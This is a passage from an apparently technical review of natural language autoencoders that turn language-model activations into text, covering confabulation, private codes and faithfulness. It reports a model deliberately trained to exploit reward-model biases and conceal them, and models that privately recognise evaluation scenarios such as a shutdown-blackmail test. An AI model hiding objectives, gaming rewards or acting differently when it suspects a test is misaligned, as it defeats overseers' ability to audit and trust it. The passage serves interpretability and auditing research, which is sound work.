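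The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. It takes the description as input, and each training step adjusts its weights to bring its output closer to the original activation. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of separate words. A small change in its weights can make the word "peanut" slightly more or less likely, but it can't make the word itself slightly different, so the error can't be traced back through it. In the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor turns each into a vector, and a smaller error earns a higher reward. Training then makes the better descriptions in the group more likely and the worse ones less likely. Each batch updates both the verbalizer and the reconstructor.

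The text affects $\mathcal{L}$ only through $R(z)$, so any string the reconstructor can turn into the right vector is as good as a clear sentence. In practice, some early runs without the summary stage degenerated into garbled text even though the FVE increased.

Readability comes from the summaries and from a penalty added to the verbalizer's objective. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain that the penalty compares the verbalizer's current probabilities for the next token with those it had just after the summary stage. If $V_0$ is the verbalizer at that earlier point and $r$ is the reward, the verbalizer in outline maximises

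$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(h,z)] \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[V(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,V_0(\cdot \mid h)\big],$$

with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. A verbalizer that drifts into strings of symbols pays heavily, because $V_0$ would almost never have written them. But the penalty does not check facts. A false sentence costs little if $V_0$ might well have written it about the same activation.

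The verbalizer could also cheat in readable English by quoting the original text for the reconstructor to process again. Descriptions do sometimes quote sentences word for word. A description can't reproduce a whole training passage, because it has fewer than 500 tokens and the passages are longer than that. But it could quote a short text in full, such as the parent's fifteen-token message.

### Better reconstruction and modest gains in information

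FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling adds about the same amount. For Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors to raise FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The method also works outside Anthropic. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by ceselder, reports a rise from 53% to about 78% over 800 steps.

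Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests to measure whether the descriptions also become more informative as FVE rises. The tests cover information that they could expect an activation to hold, such as a user's gender or occupation when the context reveals it. Another language model then used the descriptions to recover that information. Scores on these tests rose with FVE for all three Claude models.

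Some of the gains from reinforcement learning were small. On the classification test, it raised the score of the NLA for Opus 4.6 from 83% to 86%, so most of the verbalizer's success on this test came from its earlier training to imitate Claude's summaries. The researchers suggest that the missing information may be absent from the activation, that the test may be noisy, or that some information may be hard to put into words.

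A related experiment fits this reading. The researchers took verbalizers from four points in training and trained them further as activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about activations. All of them did better than a model with no earlier training on activations. But more reinforcement learning did not consistently help, and the version from just after the summary stage sometimes beat later ones. Training a model to reproduce the text that came before the activation takes less compute, and it was often about as good a preparation.

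FVE is also a poor way to compare target models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the other two throughout, yet it did best on four of the five tests, though differences between the target models make this result hard to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that a language model given the full original text would probably do well on every test. Researchers can therefore use the tests to track an NLA's progress, but not to show that its descriptions add anything to the text.

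Writing quality may decline over training partly because of an avoidable detail of the reward. The researchers applied a logarithm to the reward to limit the effect of a few very large errors in Gemma. The logarithm became unnecessary once they scaled every activation to length 1. In informal experiments, removing it slowed training and slightly lowered some scores, but the writing was substantially better at the same FVE. So packing more bits into each token probably explains only some of the decline.

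Length is also an obstacle for human readers. A 500-token description is about 375 words and takes nearly two minutes to read, so the auditor with one minute per activation couldn't finish it, let alone check it. The 150-token descriptions from the Qwen2.5-7B runs take about half a minute.

### Rewriting the text to look for a private code

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of a private code in the descriptions. When they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

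Two harsher rewrites lowered FVE substantially, and these losses may have grown late in training. One compressed the description into two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it coherent. The researchers point out that some loss is expected because both rewrites remove information. This fully explains the loss from compression, but it is a less complete explanation for the loss from removing contradictions. A person would reject at least one of two incompatible claims, yet having both apparently helps reconstruction. Perhaps each claim describes a possibility that the activation leaves open, such as a limerick in one and a children's rhyme in the other. People could learn to read the descriptions this way, but it isn't their literal meaning.

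Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a paraphrase test on a released NLA for a Qwen model. Paraphrasing a description worsened the match only 2.1% as much as replacing it with a description of a different conversation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the paraphrases, and because it is a close relative of the model inside the NLA, the two may word things similarly. Even so, the result agrees with Anthropic's, which came from a different target model.

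These tests apply to the amount of training the systems have had so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that with enough optimisation the text would probably become something only the reconstructor could use.

### True themes and invented details

A description can be in plain English and still be false. When applied to a couplet about a man who grabbed a carrot, the NLA for Opus 4.6 produced a description with the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. The researchers found such confabulations at a substantial rate.

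To see which kinds of claims are most likely to be false, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the same NLA's descriptions of ordinary text. It split each description into claims that the text could confirm or refute, and judged each one. Claims about themes, for example that a passage concerned the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, were true more often than claims about details. The details included names of people and other entities and, at the most specific, supposed quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the passage. For example, one description named the chronicle *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* when the passage was about Korean historical records but did not mention that source. Haiku sometimes misjudged a claim, so these results show patterns rather than exact rates.

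The researchers then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the passage hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is a weak check on any single claim.

A false claim can still help the reconstructor. Naming the wrong Korean king, for example, moves the reconstructed vector towards Korean court history. "The child is allergic to shellfish" would bring the reconstructor close to an activation about a child with a food allergy, but a reader who believed it would predict that the chatbot might suggest peanut butter cookies. Šekrst and Geld argue that the deletion results are what we would expect if the score rewards closeness rather than truth, and that true claims do well because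 they are usually the closest. The training results support this, since FVE rose while the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. An objective that favoured true claims should have reduced that rate.

Denamganaï tested the reconstructor on a harder comparison. A language model changed one claim in each description, for instance by replacing "trademark" with "copyright", and left at least 96% of the wording alone. The original description gave the closer match only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, where guessing would give 50%. By contrast, it gave the closer match in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. The 60.2% comes from only 35 conversations and depends on the original descriptions being true. Verbalizers often confabulate, so some of the edits probably replaced one false claim with another, which would pull the result towards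 50%.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final description appeared in the others. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise people to read for themes and to give a specific claim more weight when it recurs across tokens.

This advice is sensible, but neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text and the same verbalizer describes them all, so ten repetitions are not ten independent confirmations. The advice also helps least when the decisive fact is a detail. An auditor could be fairly confident from the descriptions that the parent's message concerns a food allergy, but the prediction about the cookies depends on the word "peanuts".

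### Checking a theme against the training data

The themes in a description can still be enough to solve a problem. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered entirely English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. In five conversations where the model switched to a different language each time, the descriptions referred to that language well before the switch, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

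The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. They looked for such examples and found them. This is among the best evidence for the method, because the descriptions led to a specific prediction that the researchers could check without the NLA, and that didn't depend on any one sentence in the descriptions being right.

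Editing the descriptions tests more directly whether their content matters to the target model. For the carrot couplet, the descriptions at the end of the first line suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the target model's activation at the line break. When the addition was large enough, the model used "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

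The added vector in that experiment might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, a problem that a second experiment avoids. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and added the resulting vector at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld agree that the state affects the choice, but argue that it could equally be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs. Small changes to the prompt also alter how often the model gives even numbers, and the behaviour does not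 seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

### Suspicions that the model does not mention

Developers test models in invented situations, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In one test, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

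To measure how common this is, the researchers generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each of the model's responses. A grading model flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test or evaluation. Its judgments matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. But nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the flags became more or less frequent when they should.

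Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first compared tests with real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for the public, reports a rate of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified (a set of programming problems). The rate in ordinary Claude conversations was below 1%. The researchers found a rate above 5% in ten of the 16 tests, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion.

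Next they altered the activations directly, using vectors computed from the difference between a prompt that announced a test and a similar one that did not. Adding the vectors raised the rate on all six tests they tried, and subtracting them lowered it. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests. A chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rates fell or stayed the same, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

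These results show that the descriptions respond to something connected with being tested, but it is less clear whether the model suspects a test. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation would change in the same way if it only encoded that the prompt was artificial or had the format of a benchmark. The objection seems strong for SWE-bench, because some descriptions name the benchmark, and a model can recognise a familiar format without concluding that it is being tested.

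An absence of flags is even less informative. On the blackmail test, the model voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The 50 sampled tokens rarely came from the relevant passage, and even the descriptions of tokens next to an openly stated suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure for comparing tests or conditions, but not for estimating how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

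### Auditing a model with a planted motive

The audit experiment has a known right answer because researchers had deliberately misaligned its target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They had added documents to its training data that described a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. For example, it would put chocolate in recipes because reward models supposedly scored such recipes higher.

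The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could question the target and use whatever tools the researchers gave it. To win, it had to report not only the target's odd habits but their underlying cause, which was that the target knew they exploited errors in reward models. Without access to the training data, auditors won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools, according to Anthropic. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to produce one of its habits, read the NLA's descriptions from across the answer, and found one that referred to "known reward model biases".

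The improvement is large, but an auditor with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. NLAs mainly helped auditors connect an odd habit with its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. Auditors who could search the data from the target's first stage of training did well without an NLA, because a search for "reward model" led almost directly to the Oxford documents.

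The choice of layer also mattered. The NLA in the audit described activations from just before the middle of the network, where previous work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from an NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through the network included individual biases but not the idea that connected them. An auditor who didn't already know what was hidden in the target would have had less reason to choose the earlier layer.

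It is also unclear how much of the crucial information came from the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained this NLA only on generic text, but started it from the weights of the misaligned model, as they would when auditing a real one. The verbalizer therefore had its own implicit knowledge of the Oxford documents. When a description named the Oxford study, the activation may have contained a reference to it, or only a hint that the verbalizer filled in from its own knowledge. The difference may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it does matter to someone who wants to know what the model was representing at a particular moment.

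### Chalnev's version, and why probes did better

In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev independently developed nearly the same design, using the open model Qwen3-8B. Chalnev first trained the verbalizer on about 50,000 examples of answering questions about activations or predicting nearby tokens. The main stage used reinforcement learning, with four candidate descriptions of 128 tokens each per activation and a penalty for departing from the base model's language.

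The cosine similarity between original and rebuilt activations was about 0.8. For two vectors of length 1, this makes the squared distance $2 - 2(0.8) = 0.4$. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) would be about 0.6 if the average activation were zero, and lower if the activations share a common direction. The descriptions were usually specific enough to tell activations apart. In a pool of 1,000 activations, the rebuilt vector was closest to its own original 95.7% of the time.

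Chalnev then compared the descriptions with linear probes on yes/no questions. A probe answered each question from the activation, while GPT-5 answered it from the description and weights showing which parts of the description the reconstructor relied on most. The "last token" columns use the final activation of each text, and the "average" columns average over all positions.

| What the question concerned | Probe, last token | Text, last token | Probe, average | Text, average |
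|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% | 87.0% | 79.5% |
| Gender, from a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% | 96.2% | 70.8% |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% | 98.5% | 91.2% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% | 96.7% | 63.4% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% | 99.2% | 54.8% |
| Language, after multilingual training | 99.5% | 78.5% | 99.2% | 85.5% |

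The probe beat the verbalizer every time. The gap was smallest for sports news, where the answer is the topic of the text, and much larger for gender and language. Chalnev's main explanation is that 128 tokens are too few to preserve everything in the activation. The verbalizer is at a further disadvantage because it writes without access to the question. Training data also matters a lot. The first verbalizer had trained only on English, so mentioning a text's language had never been useful, and adding other languages raised its language score from 50.7% to 78.5%.

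The descriptions did even worse on arithmetic. Given the activation just after an expression such as "4 * 7 =", they contained the exact answer 46% of the time when it had one digit, and never when it had two or three. They mostly repeated a few numbers, such as 5, 10, 12 and 15. For two-digit answers they had the first digit right 52% of the time, but three of those four numbers begin with 1, so luck may account for much of that. A linear probe found the first digit every time, so the activation held this information and the text lost it. Chalnev took the idea for this test from *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, where a question-answering model also produced the same numbers for every problem, even for 1 + 1.

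Chalnev's second explanation is that the objective rewards guesses about the surrounding text. For a story where Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. The description kept the structure of the situation but got the details wrong, much like the thematic accuracy that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in Claude. The reconstructor's head start makes the problem worse, because a plausible imitation of the original passage is an easy way to exploit that head start.

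The verbalizer may also make inferences that the target model has not made. Suppose a researcher wants to know how far the target model has got with a calculation. If the activation reveals enough of the problem, the verbalizer can solve it while writing the description. The description will then give the correct answer even if the target model had not yet reached it, and checking the description against the original problem won't show which model solved it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but expect it to be less serious than when someone asks the target model a follow-up question, because the verbalizer works from one activation rather than the whole conversation.

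## When false descriptions still let the decoder succeed

In 2026, researchers tested whether reinforcement learning corrects a natural language autoencoder (NLA) that has learned to write from false summaries, as it should if good reconstruction required true descriptions. They trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B several times, changing only the summaries, and used ordinary summaries in a control run. They used Anthropic's published code with 20,000 documents, a fifth of the usual number, and limited each description to 150 tokens.

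### Training removed useless text but kept false text

In one run, the researchers ended every summary with the same sentence, the Roman senator Cato the Elder's call to destroy Carthage. After the supervised stage, the verbalizer added this sentence to all its descriptions. Reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. A sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information about a particular activation, and it takes up tokens that could provide some.

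In another run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the points themselves, such as by comparing the momentum of a list to Carthaginian trade. This was only slightly harder to remove. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps only 0.6% did. At the end, two out of 1,000 mentioned it, neither with any affection, and one of those was about Carthage College. So an irrelevant slant in Claude's summaries probably won't last, at least if it makes the useful information take more words.

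False descriptions were much more persistent. For the third run, the researchers told Claude to identify the two or three features most useful for predicting the next words, and then to write something related but false. One text advertised a workshop in Amsterdam on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and broke off after the word "wheat". Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century, and that "wheat" ended a digression about Japanese pottery.

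To measure the effect on the finished descriptions, the researchers took activations from 1,000 texts outside the training data. Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims, roughly one or two per sentence, and scored each claim against the text from 0 (false or nonsensical) to 1 (true). The researchers told it to give generous partial credit and skip anything it couldn't check. They call the result plausibility because it measures agreement with the text, which may differ from what the target model was computing.

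| Summaries used at the start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The pair that started from false summaries almost caught up in reconstruction, though over 99% of its claims remained implausible. The control's descriptions became less plausible as its reconstructions improved. That decline is worse than the result Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found for Claude, where the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

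A sample text about an exercise routine stopped partway through a word, at "exer". In the control's description, the text was marketing for rehabilitation equipment for elderly people. In the false-start description, it was a book about exercise. Both descriptions got the general theme and the last token right, but most of their details were made up.

Denamganaï notes that the experiment doesn't establish whether a language model can validly judge plausibility. Scoring whole claims may also miss some accurate content. The sentence about "wheat" and Japanese pottery is false, but it correctly identifies the last word of the text. A reconstructor can use that word even if the judge gives the sentence no credit.

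The experiment used one small, fairly old model and little data. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 produces much truer descriptions, despite a lower FVE of 0.61. Judges found 64% of its claims about themes plausible, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. The two evaluations used different judges and texts, so their percentages are hard to compare exactly, but a higher FVE clearly doesn't guarantee truer descriptions.

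The starting verbalizer wrote false claims here, so the usual penalty for departing from it may also have helped preserve them. The penalty didn't stop the sentence about Carthage from being dropped, although dropping one sentence is a smaller change than correcting every claim. Most likely, truer claims offered too little extra reward to make the change worthwhile.

### How a false description can help

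The researchers suggest two explanations. The simpler is that the few accurate words account for most of the reconstructor's success. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly. An activation depends heavily on the token it belongs to, so a description that repeats the same word makes the activation easier to reconstruct.

Earlier work supports this explanation. Descriptions in these NLAs typically have three paragraphs, and the last is about the final token. Removing that paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two made little difference. In a short side experiment, the researchers trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of each summary. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps, close to the control's 0.70.

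The last paragraph of the description also covers what the final token is part of and what might follow it, so the side experiment doesn't show that the token alone is enough. But it suggests that most of a description can be irrelevant to its score. Ordinary NLAs could take the same shortcut, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also told Claude to end each summary with the last token and its role. An auditor learns little from this, since the last token is already visible in the transcript.

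The other explanation is that the falsehoods follow a pattern. If Claude, when told to invent an origin, usually moves Latin American crafts to Portugal and Canadian ones to Norway, the reconstructor could learn to treat "Portuguese" as a sign of Latin America. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up another model's preference for an animal by training on numbers that model generated.

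A pattern like this would be a private code, because the reconstructor would rely on "Portuguese" for something other than its plain meaning. Paraphrasing would not expose it, since "a craft from Portugal" and its French translation would still point the reconstructor to Latin America. The rewriting tests on Claude's descriptions found little sign of a code based on wording, but they can't rule out one made of consistent false statements.

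Removing the final-token quotations from the false-start descriptions would help distinguish the two explanations. If the FVE fell sharply, that would suggest the decoder had relied mostly on the accurate quotations, but if much of it remained, the false statements themselves would have to contain information the decoder can use.

### Finding the right activation and finding the truth

Denamganaï uses referential games, which derive from the philosopher David Lewis's work on signalling, to explain why successful reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. In these games, a speaker sees something and sends a message about it to a listener, who must act on the message. The listener rebuilds what the speaker saw in a generative game, or scores several candidates in a discriminative game and should rank the right one highest.

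Training an NLA is a generative game, because the reconstructor rebuilds one activation and never has to choose between candidates. But an overseer wants to use the description to tell which of several possible statements about the activation is true.

Suppose there are four activations, one from the parent's message about peanuts and the others from a question about car insurance, a Latin exercise and a football report. The verbalizer writes, "A parent wants baking ideas for a class; the child is allergic to shellfish." A listener can easily match this to the parent's message. But if the listener then has to choose between two accounts of that activation, one with a peanut allergy and one with a shellfish allergy, the description leads to the wrong answer. The description is enough to identify the activation, but not to distinguish a true account of it from a close false one.

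Denamganaï tested both abilities on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 40 real conversations. The reconstructor stood in for the overseer. It turned each candidate account $c$ into a vector $R(c)$, and the score was that vector's similarity to the original activation $h$:

$$s(c) = \cos\big(R(c), h\big).$$

The verbalizer's descriptions beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against rivals that differed in one false claim, such as "copyright" for "trademark", they won only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73% that includes chance. Changing two or four claims did not make the rivals clearly easier to reject. In a separate line-up of 40 activations, the descriptions picked out the right one 95% of the time.

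The rivals were still readable after the edits, since the decoder could use them to pick out the right activation 94.9% of the time. It also seems to prefer true descriptions slightly. When Denamganaï replaced single words mechanically, without trying to change a claim, the originals won between 48% and 51% of comparisons under six methods. Denamganaï had expected fluent falsehoods to be harder to reject than these mechanical edits, but they were slightly easier.

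The geometry explains why the preference is so weak. The reconstructor normally misses the true activation by an angle of about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, in a direction nearly at right angles to the existing error. If the directions were exactly at right angles, the new error would be

$$\arccos(\cos 22^\circ \cos 1.6^\circ) \approx 22.06^\circ.$$

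This matches the result for a rival description that differed in one claim, which increased the error by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. The verbalizer's reward therefore depends far more on wording that suits the reconstructor than on getting a single detail right.

Unfamiliar wording does not explain why the reconstructor had difficulty with the rival descriptions, which an outside model wrote. The same model's paraphrases typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as switching to another conversation's description did. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. But about one paraphrase in 20 moved it more than 25% as far, and there was no way to tell from the text which ones would.

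### What the 60% figure can support

The test treats the verbalizer's own description as true, so some comparisons were probably between two false claims. If only a quarter of the edited claims were true before editing, and the reconstructor chose at random in the remaining comparisons, an overall accuracy of 60.2% would mean that it chose correctly in 91% of the comparisons that had a correct answer. If half were true, the figure would be 70%. The reconstructor might therefore favour true claims more reliably than the overall accuracy suggests, even though the differences in score are tiny.

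Denamganaï presents the reconstructor as an unusually favourable stand-in for a human overseer, because it trained with the verbalizer and its score uses the real activation. But its task differs from a person's in one respect. A person who reads "trademark" in the description will choose "trademark" over "copyright" every time, and will be right only if the verbalizer was right. The experiment is better evidence about the reward, which gives the verbalizer little reason to choose the correct word, than about how well people would read the descriptions.

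The high identification score may also reflect only summarisation, since a summary of a conversation is enough to distinguish it from 39 unrelated ones. Denamganaï cites work by Audrey Anurin in which released NLAs behave largely as summarisers, and one model's descriptions remain useful to another model's reconstructor. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev likewise took successful retrieval mostly as confirmation that the training cycle worked, rather than evidence that the descriptions were good.

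All of the rivals concerned facts that the conversation could settle. Someone who read the transcript might have answered perfectly, but Denamganaï did not test this. An overseer who has the transcript needs an NLA for questions that the transcript leaves open, such as what the model plans to do. The reconstructor could be better or worse at distinguishing between claims about those questions.

### Sufficient for reconstruction, but not necessarily true

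Šekrst and Geld reach a similar conclusion through a philosophical argument. They call an explanation faithful if it gives a state the role that the state actually has in producing the output. Reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough information to recover the state, so a description can pass and still give the state the wrong role.

In one hypothetical example, a state is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The first part of the description identifies the state, and the second attributes a purpose to it. If the first part already lets the reconstructor recover the activation, the purpose could be wrong without affecting the score. One could instead write that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only if the new wording moved the reconstructed vector.

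Intervening on the model is a stricter test. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude Haiku 3.5 answers "Austin". When researchers replaced its internal feature for Texas with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is evidence that the model used the Texas feature to get from Dallas to Austin.

Šekrst and Geld use the same example to show what reconstruction misses. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first indicates how the model got from the question to Texas. A reconstructor that recovered only the idea of Texas would score them equally. They admit this is an idealisation, because a real activation holds much more than the idea of Texas.

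Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones. This is the best reply to the argument, and it counts against the strongest version, in which truth makes no difference to the score.

The reply is limited, however, because deleting a true claim can also remove its topic. If a description loses the claim that a user asked about trademarks, it may lose the legal theme too. Changing "trademark" to "copyright" keeps the theme and makes only the detail false, and Denamganaï found that changes of this kind barely reduced reconstruction quality. In the false-start experiment, an encoder and decoder reached nearly the same FVE with hardly any plausible claims. The deleted claims were also all about the input text, so the results don't show whether true claims about the model's reasons or plans help the reconstructor more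 than false ones.

Good evidence supports Šekrst and Geld's more careful claim, that the characterising words in a description affect the score through where they move the reconstructed vector, whether or not the words are true. Šekrst and Geld overstate their case when they conclude that the score is completely insensitive to these words. They concede elsewhere that such words can move the reconstruction, as happened when researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized".

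The usual advice is to treat an NLA's descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that this works best where it is least needed. Researchers can search a model's training data to check why it switched languages. They also know what an objective is when it was planted for an experiment, but they may have no independent record of a hidden objective in a deployed model.

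One proposal is to give descriptions separate fields for what identifies a state and what characterises it, and to mark untested characterisations as hypotheses. Developers would also publish the false-claim rate among the claims they can check, and treat it as a lower bound on the error rate for the rest. For the control run on Qwen2.5-7B, that bound would be about 92%, so relying on any single claim would be hard to justify.

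One suggested test for claims about a state's role is to edit the words that describe the role and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score is no evidence for those words. If it does, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the target model's activation and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This takes little effort and can identify claims worth investigating, but a positive result is ambiguous, because adding a vector that means "even numbers are penalized" could change a model's answer even if the model had never represented anything about rewards. Removing the supposed belief and checking whether the behaviour disappears would test the original claim more directly.

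### Training against close rivals

Denamganaï proposes adding the missing game to training. Alongside reconstruction, the system would have to rank a true account above false ones that closely resemble it. A typical objective for such a game is

$$\max\!\Big(0,\; \gamma - s(c_0) + \max_k s(c_k)\Big),$$

where $c_0$ is the true account, $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ are the rivals, and $\gamma$ is a chosen margin. The penalty is zero only when the true account beats the best rival by at least $\gamma$. For the parent's message, $c_0$ would mention a peanut allergy and the rivals might mention shellfish, milk or eggs. If the reconstructor learned to place these accounts further apart, the verbalizer would lose more reward for naming the wrong food.

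Nobody has yet shown that this works. Denamganaï suggests starting from the released NLAs, which are already slightly biased towards true accounts. A different way of scoring the reconstructor's output might also help. Denamganaï trained a small classifier that separated original descriptions from altered ones with a score of 0.903, compared with 0.533 for cosine similarity, where 0.5 is chance. But the alterations were cosmetic and kept the original claims, so the classifier may have learned to recognise rewritten text. Denamganaï has not yet run the classifier on the false rivals.

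The method also needs a reliable source of true descriptions. If developers used the verbalizer's own descriptions, as the 60.2% test did, training would reinforce its confabulations. The transcript can supply true claims about the input, but an activation may not hold every detail, and training the verbalizer to report missing details would teach it to guess.

Claims about the model's internal state are harder to label. Denamganaï suggests creating the state, for example by adding a known vector to the target model's activations while leaving the transcript unchanged. The same transcript would then come with two different internal states, and someone reading only the transcript could do no better than chance at telling them apart. Researchers would still need independent evidence that the intervention had produced the intended state, and that the altered activations were similar enough to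 those the verbalizer was trained on.

Better discrimination would probably also require longer descriptions. The verbalizer writes without access to the rivals, so it has to include any detail on which a plausible rival might differ. "A parent asking about baking and a food allergy" is enough to pick out the message from 39 unrelated ones. Rejecting close rivals could also require stating the allergen, the occasion, the number of children and who has the allergy. Each addition raises $L_{\min}$ and gives the auditor another claim to check.

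## Private codes between encoder and decoder, and training the model to be readable

A false statement may help the decoder because it is nearly right, as when a description names the wrong Korean king but still points to the right court. It may also belong to a private code, in which the decoder has learned to treat one fact as a sign of another. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) devised two tests that together can distinguish these cases, and tried several ways of removing the problem through training.

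### Reversing one claim at a time

The first test measures how much the decoder depends on a single claim. A language model takes a description $z$ and swaps one claim $c$ for an incompatible one, leaving the rest alone. The reconstructor turns both versions into vectors. If $\tilde r$ is the reconstruction score, the grounding of the claim is the drop

$$\Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c}).$$

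The score is a cosine similarity, rescaled so that 0 is the average match with an unrelated activation and 1 is a perfect match. A claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold, such as 0.05.

In one example, the target model reads a story about Mia, who has a compass. In the description she has a mirror instead, and the description scores 0.94. Changing "mirror" to another object lowers the score to 0.83, so the claim about the mirror is grounded even though it is false. A true claim can also be ungrounded, if the reconstructor ignores it.

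The result depends on edits that change only the intended claim. One language model Dingeto tried often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made claims look about seven times more grounded than they were. The model Dingeto chose changed only the intended claim 99.3% of the time.

Dingeto then audited a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary web text. Its descriptions scored 0.84, which corresponds to an FVE of about 0.71 if the rebuilt vectors have the right length. But only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

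### Why 2% is a lower bound

The reconstruction score often misses information that is present in the activations. In a related check, Dingeto used topics that the activations definitely encoded, and the score detected them only 28% of the time. If specific claims were equally hard to detect, the true figure would be about 7.5% rather than 2.1%, but they may well be harder to detect.

Denamganaï found that changing a word moves the rebuilt vector almost at right angles to its existing error, so the score barely changes even when the reconstructor has responded to the word. Repetition can also hide grounding, because if a description mentions peanuts twice, reversing one mention leaves the other to guide the reconstructor.

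A second result, which does not depend on the reversal test, comes from linear probes that Dingeto fitted directly to the activations. On a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%, the probes scored about 18% on the gist of a text but only about 6% on specific facts. Averaging the activations over all positions raised the gist score to about 50%. Weak probes would lower both scores, so the threefold gap between the first two figures is more reliable than either figure alone. The gap could still be misleading if the network stores specific facts in a nonlinear form more often than it stores gist that way.

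The gap suggests that many of the missing details were never in the activation, at least in a form a probe could read. Reading a different layer would help only a little. For 316 false claims, Dingeto checked whether the target model's output step, applied to the activation, would rank the correct word among its top 50. It did for 0.6% of the claims at the layer the NLA reads, and for 10.1% at the last layer tested.

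### Stories with known answers

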